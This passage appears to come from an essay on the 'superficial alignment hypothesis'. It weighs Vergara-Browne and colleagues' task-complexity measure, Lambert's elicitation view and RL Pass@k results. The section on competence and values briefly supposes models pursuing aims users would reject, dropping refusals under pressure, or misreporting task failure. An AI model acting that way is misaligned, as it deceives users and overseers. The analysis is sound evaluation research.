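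A large number of examples may also contain less information than it seems. The study's expanded GSM8K training set has 395,000 examples but compresses to about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes, while pretraining used terabytes. A curve can therefore rise over thousands of examples even if they add little information in total.

The answer works, but only for a weaker claim than the one the critics attacked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high its score, to meet the new definition. A critic could accept every number in their study and still reject the word "superficial", especially for SmolLM3, whose best mathematics score required replacing the whole model.

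Lambert objects partly to the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he calls the hypothesis wrong, but he also believes that post-training mainly extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed by improving everything around them. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an AI2 assistant whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same. He argues that gains of that size are far from superficial.

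Lambert therefore agrees with the hypothesis's defenders about where most abilities come from, but disagrees about how much it matters to bring them out. Raghavendra and colleagues also differ on where abilities come from, since they hold that post-training can teach new skills. Lambert accepts that it can, but thinks it is often safer to assume that a model was exposed to the skill in pretraining, because it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

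Reinforcement learning experiments haven't settled whether post-training adds new abilities. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to base models raised Pass@k by 10 to 30 points, and describes this as strong evidence that the training does more than rerank existing answers. In the larger sampling experiments, the advantage disappeared at 256 attempts, so the conclusion may depend on k. The evidence better supports the claim that a small amount of added information can have a large effect than the claim that post-training never adds an ability.

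### Competence and values

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they use "adapt" rather than "align" for fitting models to tasks, to prevent confusion with AI safety. The LIMA paper uses "alignment" to mean turning a base model into a useful assistant, while in AI safety the word usually means making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend. MT-Bench, IFEval, GSM8K and SWE-bench measure competence, so a model could score well on all of them while pursuing aims that its users would reject.

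The harmful requests in URIAL's test set are its closest test of safety. When a prompted base model refuses one, it is continuing a document in which an assistant refuses, and the smaller Llama 2 models partly copied the refusal from a demonstration. Such a test is weak evidence of what the same model would do after a user had argued with it for ten turns, or when an honest report would reveal that it had failed at its task. A tuned assistant's higher scores don't show what it would do in those situations either. That a short prompt can reproduce an assistant's manner therefore isn't evidence that safety training is shallow, or that a base model already has good values.

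Task complexity could still be useful for one safety question. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model shortens the program needed for a dangerous task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

If the difference is small, publishing the weights makes the task only slightly easier for an attacker. Researchers can't yet measure this difference, because estimating $C(T_\delta)$ means finding the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model. Even a good estimate would describe only what people could get the model to do, so researchers would need other tests to find out how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.
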